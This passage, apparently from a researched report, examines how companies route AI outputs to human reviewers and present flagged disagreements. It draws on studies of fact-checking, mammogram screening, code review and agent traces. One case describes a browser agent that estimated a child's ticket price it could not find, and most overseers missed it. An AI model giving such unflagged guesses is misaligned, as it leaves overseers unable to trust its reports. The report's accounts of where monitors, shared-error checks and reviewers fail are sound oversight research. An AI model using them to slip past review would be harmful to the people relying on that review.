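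Only items with known answers can show whether reviewers are right, and those results are mixed. Krishna and colleagues' reviewers did well on altered clauses. But the programmers who judged single assertions and the online workers in "Bias in the Loop" missed many faults, although both groups had a small item and one clear question. Narrowing a task removes some causes of error, but it doesn't supply missing knowledge. (Whether splitting can help people to check work beyond their own skill is a separate question.)

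### Splitting one research report

Suppose a company that makes bicycle locks asks an AI research system whether to start selling in Germany. The system writes a ten-page report with 16 sourced statements, two calculations and two main conclusions. Here is one way to divide the review.

| Question | What the reviewer sees | Number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source support this statement? | The statement and the source | 16 |
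| Is this calculation right? | The inputs, the method and the result | 2 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the findings? | The conclusion and the findings it relies on | 2 |
| What is missing? | The company's request first, then the report | 1 |
| Is the report good enough to act on? | The request and the whole report | 1 |

The 16 source checks are the easiest to write and would make up most of the work, but they might not find most of the faults. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research requests and applied them to reports from three commercial AI systems. In 45% to 50% of the failures, the report either did not meet a requirement that a well-informed reader would expect without asking, or did not properly combine information from several sources. If German insurers recognised only certified locks, a report on selling locks in Germany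 could cite every source correctly and still not mention this.

The reviewer who looks for omissions should list what the report ought to cover before reading it. Otherwise the report's headings will influence what the reviewer thinks belongs there, much as an AI's answer sways a reviewer who sees it first. Each item on the list then becomes a narrow question, such as whether the report covers import rules or names the main competitors. For common requests, the company can reuse and improve the list. Even a good list will miss things, so the reviewer should still be asked whether anything else is missing.

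The text should be divided into pieces that a reviewer can judge separately. Krishna and colleagues found that whole sentences often contained too many facts, so they split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation. For example, "Sales rose 12% in 2025 because of new theft laws" contains a figure and a cause, and a source might support only the figure. But if the pieces are too small, a reviewer may have to reread the paragraph to find out what "they" or "this increase" refers to. Someone should also check that the pieces are consistent with each other, because a report can give one market size on page 2 and another on page 7, with a genuine source for each.

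Giving each check to a different person can increase the total review time. In one part of the summary experiment, reviewers needed about 116 seconds for each of the first five clauses, but a median of 41 seconds over all clauses, because they came to know the source. At those speeds, one person would need about 17 minutes to check 16 clauses from the same source, while 16 people checking one clause each would need about 31 minutes in total. Using one reviewer saves less time when every statement cites a different source, as many do in a research report.

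The final question, about the whole report, should probably go to someone who has not done the narrow checks. Yang and colleagues cite research on halo effects, where a rater's overall impression influences the scores on individual criteria. Answers to narrow questions can also influence the overall judgment. The annotators who chose the answer with more passed questions 89% of the time may have been adding up their earlier answers instead of making a fresh judgment. A separate reader costs more, but is more likely to notice what the questions left out.

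### Combining twenty answers

Even accurate reviewers make mistakes somewhere in a long list. If each of the 20 narrow checks is right 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, all 20 are right only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time. The effect on the report's verdict depends on how the company combines the answers. The table assumes that reviewers catch 95% of faults and wrongly reject 5% of sound pieces.

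| When the company rejects the report | Sound reports rejected | Reports with one fault rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Any check fails | 64% | 98% |
| At least two checks fail | 26% | 60% |
| A second person confirms any failed check | 5% | 91% |

Rejecting a report whenever any check fails catches nearly every faulty report, but it also sends back almost two-thirds of the sound ones. Requiring two failures makes little sense, because one serious fault is enough to ruin a report. Having a second person recheck only the pieces the first person rejected works much better, and it adds just one check per sound report on average.

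These results depend on high accuracy. If both people caught only 60% of faults, the recheck would confirm just 36% of them. When a missed fault would do serious harm, the company should let a single rejection stand until someone resolves the disagreement. The mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. If one tired person does all 20 checks, the mistakes will cluster, so more reports will have none and some will have several.

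Different rules may suit different kinds of question, because a single false statement can make a report incorrect but a single irrelevant sentence doesn't make it irrelevant. Sharma and colleagues handle this by giving each criterion a weight from −5 to 5, with negative weights for faults. They score a report by adding up the weights of the criteria it meets and dividing by the total of the positive weights. Criteria weighted 4 or 5 in either direction are mandatory, and the rest are optional.

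A report can still get a high weighted score when it fails a mandatory criterion. For example, a report that meets 20 optional criteria worth 3 points each but fails one mandatory criterion worth 5 scores 60 out of 65, or 92%. Sharma and colleagues point out that a score of 60% might mean dangerous gaps in the essentials or just a lack of polish. A company that uses review to block bad reports should therefore require every report to meet all mandatory criteria and use the score only to compare the reports that do.

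Partial credit also makes grades harder to interpret. When Sharma and colleagues replaced three grades (satisfied, partially satisfied and not satisfied) with two, agreement between people and AI graders rose by about 20 percentage points. Some of that rise is because fewer options leave less room to disagree. But reviewers may also use a middle grade for different things, such as a half-supported claim or their own uncertainty. A yes-or-no question with a separate "cannot tell" option distinguishes these cases.

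The whole-report verdict shouldn't be averaged with the results of the narrow checks, because it is mainly useful when it differs from them. If every narrow check passes and the last reader still rejects the report, that reader should say why. Often the reason will be a fault that nobody had listed, like the harms found with Sparrow's general rule. The company can then add a specific question about that fault to the review of the next report.

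## Which outputs should be sent to a person?

A company can't have a person review every output, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones to send. Most rules rely on one of four signals, and each signal misses a different kind of fault.

| Outputs that go to a person | Faults that get through |
|---|---|
| Those with high stakes or effects that are hard to undo | Faults in outputs that look minor |
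| Those the model is unsure about | Confident mistakes |
| Those on which two models, or a model and a person, disagree | Mistakes that both make |
| Those drawn by chance | Most faults, because the sample is small |

### Stakes and reversibility

The benefit of reviewing an item is roughly the chance that it is faulty, times the chance that the reviewer catches the fault, times the harm this prevents. Suppose 5% of an agent's emails contain a mistake that costs $20 to fix, while one in 500 of its database deletions is a mistake that costs $50,000. If reviewers catch 60% of faults, reviewing an email saves 60 cents on average and reviewing a deletion saves $60. Reviewers should check the deletions first, even though they are 25 times less likely to be faulty.

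Reversibility mainly affects when the review has to happen. A person can check a change to a test server the next day, because someone can still undo it, but a payment or a deletion needs approval beforehand.

A rule based on stakes is easy to write as a list of action types, but an action's type doesn't always show how much is at stake. A one-line change to a settings file can take down a whole service. Such lists also tend to grow, and if every team adds its own work, the queue soon contains everything again. A list that includes deletions also doesn't identify which deletions are wrong, so a company with many high-stakes items needs another signal to choose among them.

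### The model's own confidence

A model can state how sure it is, or a company can ask it the same question several times and count how often it repeats an answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested the second method on 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions. Answers that a model repeated more often were more likely to be right, but the link was fairly weak, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 (1 is a perfect ordering). The method was least useful with the most consistent frontier model, which was overconfident without being more accurate.

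*Enhancing Evidence Synthesis Efficiency* (Hu, Tomini and colleagues, 2025) combined stated confidence with disagreement. The system screened 2,000 research papers for a review on measles. One model run answered the screening questions and gave its confidence in each answer. A second run then had to choose a different answer or reply that none of the alternatives fitted. The system sent a paper to a person if the first run's confidence was low or the second run chose a different answer. Human review of about 20% of the work raised accuracy from 83.6% to 94.6%, assuming reviewers always answer correctly.

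Review helped less when the question was worded differently. The 94.6% came from asking whether a study was "reporting on" measles. When the question was whether measles was the "main focus", the model did better alone (88.1%) but reached only 91.1% with review. The rule sent reviewers about two-thirds of the model's errors with the first wording but only a quarter with the second, partly because the second wording led it to send fewer papers. Both results with review assume that reviewers make no mistakes. If they fixed only 60% of the errors they received, both would be about 90%, or lower if they also changed some right answers to wrong ones.

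### A stricter or looser screen

Any screen that produces a score needs a threshold, and lowering it catches more faults. Suppose that lowering it in the running example increases the number of faulty outputs flagged from 90 to 98 out of 100, but also increases the share of the 9,900 sound outputs flagged from 5% to 20%.

| | Stricter screen | Looser screen |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs flagged | 90 | 98 |
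| Sound outputs flagged | 495 | 1,980 |
| Items in the queue | 585 | 2,078 |
| Faulty share of the queue | 15% | 5% |
| Review time at five minutes each | 49 hours | 173 hours |
| Reviewers' catch rate | 60% | 50% |
| Faults found | 54 | 49 |

The looser screen misses two faults instead of ten, but the company finds fewer faults in total because reviewers catch only 50% of those they see. That lower catch rate is an assumption, but it is plausible because the queue is more than three times as long and faults are a third as common in it. The looser screen finds more faults only if reviewers catch more than 55% of the faults they see.

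The looser screen sends reviewers 1,493 more items, which contain only eight faults (about 0.5%). Even if reviewers still caught 60% of faults, they would find only about five more for an extra 124 hours of work. If the company has only 49 hours for review, the looser screen is far worse. Reviewers would get through 585 of the 2,078 items, and if they chose them at random, they would find about 17 faults instead of 54. A company that wants the looser screen should at least have people review the highest-scoring items first.

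### When two models make the same mistake

Disagreement between two models looks like a better signal than one model's confidence, because the second model has no stake in the first one's answer. But it exposes a mistake only if the second model doesn't make it too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the share of false claims that both models accept as

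p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 5 in every 1,000. If the weaker model also accepts every false claim that the better one does, both accept 50. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues found for models' yes-or-no answers, both accept 21. Disagreement then exposes 29 of the better model's 50 errors, and nobody hears about the rest.

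One study tested 15 open-weight models on five collections of true and false claims. Simple classifiers trained to judge each claim from a model's internal activity were more accurate than the model's own answers. But disagreement between two such classifiers exposed only about 40% of the better one's errors on average.

Pairing models from different developers may reduce their shared errors only slightly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors, but so do more accurate models, which means the best checkers may also be the most alike. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, pairing across model families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of classifier, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. A company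 choosing a second model should therefore consider its accuracy before who developed it.

Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, though fewer than one such shared failure would be expected if their errors were independent. The judges must have disagreed on the other 659 items. Sending people every item with any disagreement would therefore have meant sending about two-thirds of the total, and could still have missed the 51 that every judge got wrong.

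Majority votes are no safer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so in about nine in ten cases where the majority was wrong, another model had the right answer. Disagreement was therefore a useful sign that an answer needed review, but before relying on it, a company would need to know how often models also disagree when the majority is right.

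As with human reviewers, agreement between models doesn't show that they are right. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models that classified students' difficulties in mathematics tutoring agreed substantially with each other (kappa of 0.76 to 0.78) but only moderately with the human consensus (0.52 to 0.60).

A contradiction check can find some shared mistakes without anyone knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave models a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, they share at least one error, and a person can review the claims. The check exposed 30% to 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the dataset, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true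 one, because each model's answers are consistent.

### AI as the second reader of mammograms

Medicine has long had a counterpart to disagreement between a model and a person. In the UK's breast-screening programme, two people read each mammogram. At many centres, if they disagree, further readers arbitrate by deciding whether to recall the woman for tests. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when AI replaces the second reader. They used past mammograms from two London centres and kept the first reader's original decision. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases as they normally would. Google built the AI system, and some Google staff worked on the study.

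After exclusions, the study covered 45,602 women. All had at least three years of follow-up, so the researchers knew about cancers that nobody had noticed at the time.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readings | 91,204 | 45,602 | −50% |
| Arbitrations, centre 1 | 891 | 2,158 | +142% |
| Arbitrations, centre 2 | 2,558 | 3,125 | +22% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 7.6 | 7.8 | Not significant |

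The centres differ because centre 1 arbitrated only disagreements, while centre 2 already arbitrated every recall. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, total reading time fell by 36% at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2. These are still large reductions, but a hospital that planned for half the work would have too few arbitrators.

Arbitrators often overruled the AI. They overruled its recall recommendations for 2,307 of 3,124 healthy women and for 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. These counts may include some women whom the first reader had also recalled. The arbitrators were right in 96% of the cases where they overruled the AI, but the other 93 cases included most of the AI's potential advantage. Before arbitration, the human reader and AI together flagged about a third of the cancers that surfaced later, either between screenings or at the next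 one, compared with about 14% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were about 8% with the AI and 6% with two human readers.

Some of the 93 overrulings were reasonable given the evidence. The researchers knew where the cancer was for 84 of these women. The AI had marked only the wrong places in 36 of those cases and only the cancer in 24. Three-quarters of the 93 cases came with earlier mammograms, compared with half of all cases arbitrated with AI. The AI couldn't use these earlier images, so readers who saw no change since the last visit may have trusted the images over the AI's mark.

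Warren and colleagues' results also show that a rule that sends only flagged cases to a person will miss any cancer that was never flagged. Neither the first reader nor the AI recalled about 250 of the 723 women who had or developed cancer. Better arbitration could not have found any of these cancers, nearly all of which surfaced later and some of which may not have been visible yet.

### Deferring with a full queue

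"Learning to defer" is the study of how an AI system can learn which cases to pass to a person. Many methods assign a fixed penalty to using a person's time, but adding an item to a long queue also delays everything behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that sends an answer to an expert when the expected loss from accepting it is greater than the penalty for the review plus the delay it causes.

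Suppose a wrong answer costs $100 and a review costs $10. When the queue is empty, the system should send an expert any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the queue is long enough that adding one more item causes $15 of delay, the threshold rises to 25%. An answer with a 20% chance of being wrong would therefore go to an expert when the queue is empty, but straight to the user when it is that long. Adjusting the threshold this way keeps total costs down, but a company should probably exempt high-stakes items from the adjustment so that dangerous actions don't skip review because the experts are busy.

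The system also has to learn how often the model is right at each level of confidence, and it learns this only from items that experts review. Suppose a model is right on 70% of its "fairly sure" answers, but the first three that experts check are all right. A system that relies on those three alone will estimate the accuracy at 100% and stop sending such answers to experts. Because accepted answers produce no feedback, it will never correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a pessimistic estimate that starts at zero and rises only as experts confirm answers. Their system therefore sends more answers to experts at first and fewer as evidence builds up.

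### Why some unflagged items need review

Saketos and colleagues assume that the model's accuracy at each confidence level stays the same, so a pessimistic start doesn't protect a company from later changes. A new version of the model or a new kind of request can make an old estimate wrong after the system has stopped checking those answers. Someone therefore has to keep reviewing a few unflagged items, chosen at random. Reviewers who choose the items themselves will tend to pick ones that look suspicious or easy, and the faults that a screen misses may be in items that look like neither.

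In the running example, the unflagged pile has one fault per thousand items, so a weekly audit of 100 will usually find nothing. But suppose an update introduces a new fault into 2% of the unflagged outputs and the screen can't detect it. If reviewers catch 60% of the faults they see, an audit of 100 items has a 70% chance of turning up at least one in the first week. A small audit is thus a reasonable alarm for a sudden failure of the screen. (A company can also use random audits to estimate the fault rate, which takes larger samples.)

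### Three aspects out of ten

A company can also choose which parts of an item to send. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Should Humans Step In?*, using 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They divided the review of a paper into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the strength of the evidence. An AI model scored all ten, and a person's judgement was available for only a few. They wanted to predict the average score that the paper's reviewers had given it.

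In the simplest model, the value of asking a person about an aspect is β² × V, where V is the variation in people's judgements that the AI's scores can't predict and β is how strongly that variation affects the overall score. The formula doesn't include the size of the gap between the AI's scores and people's, because a constant gap can be corrected without asking anyone. For example, if the AI always rates clarity two points too high, subtracting two points fixes the score. A person's answer adds a lot when the AI's errors vary, such as when it rates originality correctly on average but is often a point too high or too low.

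This explains why sending people the aspects with the largest predicted disagreement did worse than using the formula. When people judged two aspects, prediction errors were 0.08 to 0.14 points higher. With three aspects and scores from GPT-5-mini, the formula's average error was 0.475 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.481 with all ten human judgements and about 0.70 with the AI's scores alone.

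The formula chose evidence, originality and significance for every paper, so a fixed checklist of those three aspects would have worked just as well. It never chose ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned it, which left almost no variation to learn from. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend that institutions always have a person judge such aspects. Doing so for ethics added one question per paper and barely changed the accuracy.

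In this study, a language model extracted the "human judgements" from existing reviews, and no reviewer answered any questions. The same reviews supplied the scores to predict, which makes the task easier. When the researchers used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' scores, three aspects still recovered 89% to 95% of the benefit of all ten. But matching an average score is different from catching a serious flaw. Tan and colleagues also don't claim that the method saves time, since a reviewer has to read the paper anyway.

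### Which code changes still need a person?

For code, tests of AI reviewers give more direct evidence about where people are still needed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI review agents on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that developers had later confirmed. The best agent mentioned the bug in its top five comments for 71.9% of the changes, up from 47.7% for a model released about five months earlier, so such figures soon go out of date.

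Agents were less likely to catch bugs in the following kinds of change:

- large changes, and those that mixed code with tests or settings
- changes meant to fix an earlier bug
- changes whose bug wasn't visible in the altered lines, for example because it depended on another file or on knowledge of the project

Detection fell by up to 25.5% on private code from a large company, where fewer than a quarter of the bugs were visible in the changed lines. Agents opened the faulty file in 96% of reviews but diagnosed the bug in only 56%. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because the code comment and the description both stated what the code was supposed to do.

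Yang and colleagues report that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, while people alone catch 50%. The 50% results from how they built their collection of bugs, half of which reviewers had caught before the change went in and half of which they had missed. The agent caught 64.2% of the missed half, which adds 32.1 points to the people's 50. A more informative result is that the agent missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had caught. People were relatively better at finding problems that make code hard to maintain, and agents at finding severe bugs. The collection can't show how well either finds bugs that nobody has found yet, or how many of the agent's roughly six comments per change were false alarms.

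The researchers conclude that only small, low-consequence changes can go in without human review. That seems right for the models they tested, but people also find large changes the hardest to review, so sending them every one would leave them with the most difficult work. Splitting a large change before review helps both the models and the people.

### Capping what enters review

All these rules take the number of incoming outputs as given. Naito proposes limiting that number without judging the quality of submissions. An AI system that judged quality could make mistakes, and people who judged it would use up the time the limit is supposed to protect.

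Naito's proposal is for institutions such as patent offices, where anyone can submit. The office sets a maximum number of review hours per week and estimates each application's load by counting its claims, pages and references. It divides each count by the usual figure for the field, treats anything below one as one, and multiplies the results, so an application with twice the usual number of claims, pages and references scores 8. Each count can also have its own weight. Ordinary applications go straight into the queue, up to a limit per person. To submit anything beyond that, the applicant has to spend time, for example by waiting several hours at an office that checks their identity. Naito presents waiting only as proof that such a mechanism is possible and doesn't recommend it as it stands.

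The cap ensures that reviewers never exceed their hours, so they don't have to rush. But if more work keeps arriving than they can finish, the backlog grows without limit, and the office needs quotas or a lottery. In Naito's simulations, the full scheme delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training reviewers alone. That advantage usually vanished if applicants learned to game the score within about six years. Limits on submissions per verified person held up better, and the preprint server arXiv introduced one in 2026.

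Naito's score measures how long an item takes to review, not how dangerous it is, so a one-line command that deletes a database would get the lowest possible score. A cap can therefore protect reviewers' time, but a company still needs the other rules to decide how to use it. A company that instead pauses its own agents when the queue is full should check whether reviewers start spending less time on each item, because teams waiting for a paused agent may press them to approve faster.

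## How should a flagged divergence be shown to the reviewer?

Once a company has chosen an item to send, it has to decide what the reviewer will see. If an AI system writes that a museum opened in 1921 and an automated fact-checker disagrees, for example, the company could show the reviewer both conflicting versions, the evidence, the fact-checker's conclusion, or all of these.

| What the display can contain | Example |
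|---|---|
| The two conflicting versions | "The museum opened in 1921" and "The museum opened in 1912" |
| Evidence | A quotation from the museum's website, with a link |
| Reasoning | "1921 is the date of the new wing" |
| A verdict | "Inaccurate" |
| A confidence score | "62%" |
| The source of the flag | "Flagged by the AI fact-checker" |

The two versions and the evidence give the reviewer something to judge. The other elements reveal, more or less directly, what someone else concluded or who wrote what. Showing more information can be harmful, as it was in several experiments.

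### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared nine displays with unaided checking in a study at Google DeepMind. The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer.

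The researchers trained an AI fact-checker to split a sentence into claims, search the web, pick out quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence and used the most common verdict. They took the share of valid runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence.

The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Single raters, whom the researchers recruited online without testing their fact-checking skills, judged 75.1% correctly. Taking the majority verdict of several raters raised this to 80.6%.

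The AI was much less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts on those 280 sentences and the AI's on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. In a later round, raters also saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. Their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

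The 62% threshold probably makes these results look slightly better than they should, because the researchers chose it using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy. A company that set a threshold using last month's items might gain less when it applied that threshold to this month's.

### Nine displays, split by whether the AI was right

To find out which parts of the display helped, Jain and colleagues assigned raters to ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different display. The table covers the 280 low-confidence sentences. "No clear change" means any difference from the unaided raters could easily be due to chance.

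| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict only | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence score | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Lower |
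| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence score | 84% | Lower |
| Reasoning or a confidence score, without a verdict (two displays) | Higher | No clear change |
| Two opposed cases, one for each verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing raters evidence, reasoning and a verdict together helped most when the AI was right and did the most damage when it was wrong. These raters' overall accuracy of 69.8% implies that they were right on only about 45% of the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so neither is visible in the overall average.

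Quoted evidence was the only aid that clearly raised overall accuracy, from 67.3% unaided to 73.3% (p = 0.023). But with nine displays to compare, at least one result this strong would turn up by chance nearly one time in five, and most of the other displays were not clearly worse than quoted evidence. The results are more convincing when split by whether the AI was right. Displays that stated and supported a conclusion did the most harm when that conclusion was wrong.

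Evidence can help even when the AI's verdict is wrong, because the AI may find a good page and misread it. A rater who sees only the quotation can read it correctly. The safety of this display depends partly on how well the AI chooses quotations, and the researchers didn't check how often those were misleading. The AI's help also seems to have come from choosing quotations, since raters who saw the full list of search results without them took the longest and did no better than unaided raters. All the displays made raters slower, so saving time isn't a reason to adopt one.

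Low confidence scores, written warnings and bonus pay did not stop raters from following the AI's wrong verdicts. The AI's confidence on these sentences was never above 62%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two verdicts. Yet raters who saw a verdict with its score did clearly worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong. This happened even though a box above each sentence called the AI's work experimental and possibly misleading, and a tutorial had told raters to be critical of it. In a repeat of the experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting 80% of their answers right, but they still followed the AI's wrong verdicts when they saw its reasoning.

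The display with two opposed cases was meant to help raters weigh both sides. It avoided over-reliance, in the sense that raters did no worse than unaided ones when the AI was wrong, but it didn't help when the AI was right. Raters may simply have ignored it, since it contained twice as much text as the next longest display. The researchers also hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides. (Debates over several rounds raise other questions, which come up later.)

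### Why the benefit disappeared

In a third round of experiments, the raters came from the same pool but had more practice. Without help, they were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3%. Quoted evidence, which had helped before, now made no clear difference, and seeing everything, including the verdict and confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose raters adopt the AI's verdict on a quarter of these sentences, regardless of what they would have answered themselves. The AI is right on 60.5% of the sentences, so deferring lowers accuracy by 1.7 points for raters who would score 67.3% alone and by 3.4 points for those who would score 74.1%. The evidence also helps practised raters less, because they can find good sources themselves. A full display can therefore leave beginners' accuracy unchanged but lower the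 same people's accuracy a few months later.

The 91.3% result may also partly reflect practice, since the raters in that round could include people from earlier rounds, while the 89.3% came from the first, least experienced group. In the third round, overall accuracy was 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with quoted evidence, so about half of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may be due to practice. Some of the rise may also have come from weaker raters dropping out. The case for sending low-confidence items to people is stronger, since doing so improved accuracy in every round.

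A company that finds a good display should retest it once its reviewers have gained experience. Showing evidence without a verdict is still a sensible default, because it was the only display that helped beginners without clearly harming anyone.

### Which version came from the AI?

The two versions in a divergence often have different authors. A developer may have written one and an agent the other, and the reviewer may care who wrote each.

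Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, tested whether telling reviewers who wrote a fix changes their choice. They analysed the choices of 79 master's students and 14 professionals, who each saw two fixes side by side for each of four security flaws in real software and chose the better one. The researchers then told participants that a person had written one fix and an AI model the other, although AI models had written both, and let them choose again.

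Participants switched in 17% of cases when the researchers attributed their choice to the AI, and in 6% when they attributed it to a person. The whole difference came from the students. The professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under each attribution, but 14 people are too few to show that professionals have no such bias.

The researchers had checked that both fixes worked, so a switch wasn't necessarily a mistake, but the code hadn't changed. This is the opposite of automation bias, and it suggests that an "AI" label can push reviewers in either direction, depending on what they already think of AI. More than 70% of the explanations participants gave for their final choice didn't mention the author, so reviewers' comments would not reliably reveal the effect.

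Knowing who wrote a fix can help the reviewer. If an agent's fixes fail more often than a developer's, a reviewer who can't choose between two fixes on their merits should prefer the developer's. But the company can account for authorship after the review, and once the reviewer has seen the label, it can't find out what they would have thought without it. The company can get the reviewer's opinion both with and without the label by recording an answer while the author is hidden, then revealing the author and letting the reviewer change the answer.

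Which side each fix appeared on seemed to make little difference. When participants rated both fixes equally, they chose the right-hand one about half the time, and the data are consistent with a rate from 44% to 57%. Iannone and colleagues varied which fix appeared on the left, and a company should do the same. This takes no extra effort and prevents a reviewer who always picks the left-hand version from favouring one source.

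### Scores and red text

A score can also change how people judge qualities that it doesn't measure. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, asked 214 university teachers to mark the same student paper on online education. The teachers also received a report from an invented AI-detection tool, which put the paper's AI content at either 7% or 87%. Half the teachers also saw four sentences in red, all stock phrases with no obvious errors. The table shows the average mark out of 100.

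| AI content in the report | No sentences in red | Four sentences in red |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 73.3 | 71.9 |
| 87% | 60.6 | 51.6 |

The higher percentage alone lowered the mark by almost 13 points. Red text made no clear difference when the percentage was low, but it lowered the mark by another 9 points when the percentage was high, probably because the red text seemed like proof. Teachers who saw both the higher percentage and red text also rated the paper's logical structure at 2.9 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for those who saw neither, although the reports gave no information about structure.

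Some of the lower marks may be defensible. A teacher who believes a machine wrote a paper has a reason to give it less credit for originality, but that belief is a poor reason to mark down its organisation. No group marked the paper without a report, so part of the difference may come from the 7% score raising marks rather than the 87% score lowering them. The experiment also used only one paper and two extreme scores, the wording of the report changed along with the red text, and only 16 of the teachers had used such a tool before. The size of the effect may be quite different elsewhere.

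Code review could have the same problem. If a change gets a high risk score because it may leak a password, a reviewer who sees the score may also become more critical of the change's naming and structure. The company can use the score to decide which changes to send for review without showing it to the reviewer.

Red text is harder to do without, because it shows a reviewer with three minutes where to look. A neutral outline around the relevant passage in both versions would do the same without suggesting that one of them is wrong.

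### AI comments before the reviewer has looked

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) found in a controlled experiment that directing reviewers' attention has its own drawback. They planted 48 faults in small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. A third of the reviews started from scratch, a third from a review by GPT-4, and a third from a list of every planted fault, which the researchers presented as the AI's work. Reviewers could edit, delete or add comments.

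| | No AI review | GPT-4's review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per review | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| Sentences per review | 16 | 28 |
| Different lines of code with a comment, across all reviews | 484 | 371 |
| Median share of planted faults reported | 50% | 50% |

Reviewers kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 had raised and mostly stayed on the lines it had marked. They reported more problems in total, but most of the extra ones were minor. Two outside developers rated the seriousness of the problems from 1 to 3. The planted faults averaged 2.2, and GPT-4's additional points averaged 1.6. In one of those points, GPT-4 asked for more comments in code that was already fairly clear. It also missed serious faults, such as a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16.

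GPT-4's reviews already contained about 42% of the planted faults, so the developers added very few more. If the developers had independently found 50%, they and the AI together would have caught about 71%. Seeing the AI's comments first seems to have removed most of the benefit of having a second reviewer.

The AI's help didn't save time either, even when its list was complete, because reviewers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. But with only 24 reviews in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest time saving.

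AI reviewers have improved much since then, and the best one Yang and colleagues tested caught most of the known bugs. A developer who checks only what it lists will therefore miss fewer faults than the developers in this experiment did, but will still miss whatever it leaves out. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's comments only after reviewers have submitted their own. They didn't test this, but it fits their results and would be easy to try.

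The experiment also suggests that a reviewer who receives a change with any kind of flag on one line will probably concentrate on that line, as a bounded task requires. The company shouldn't then record the rest of the change as reviewed.

### Showing a long agent record

A divergence between two sentences fits on one screen, but a divergence in an agent's work may depend on a few steps in a long record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, that looked for better ways to show such records. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft tool whose agent works in a web browser.

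In the first, participants gave the agent tasks and checked its work using the existing display, which listed every action with screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. Most often, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed. Participants found the record long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer.

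The second study tried three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A cited summary explained the answer in text with links to screenshots. A checklist showed whether the agent had met each requirement of the task and listed assumptions it had made, for example that the family wasn't bringing guests.

| Display | Correct verdicts when the agent was wrong | Correct verdicts when the agent was right | Average time |
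|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

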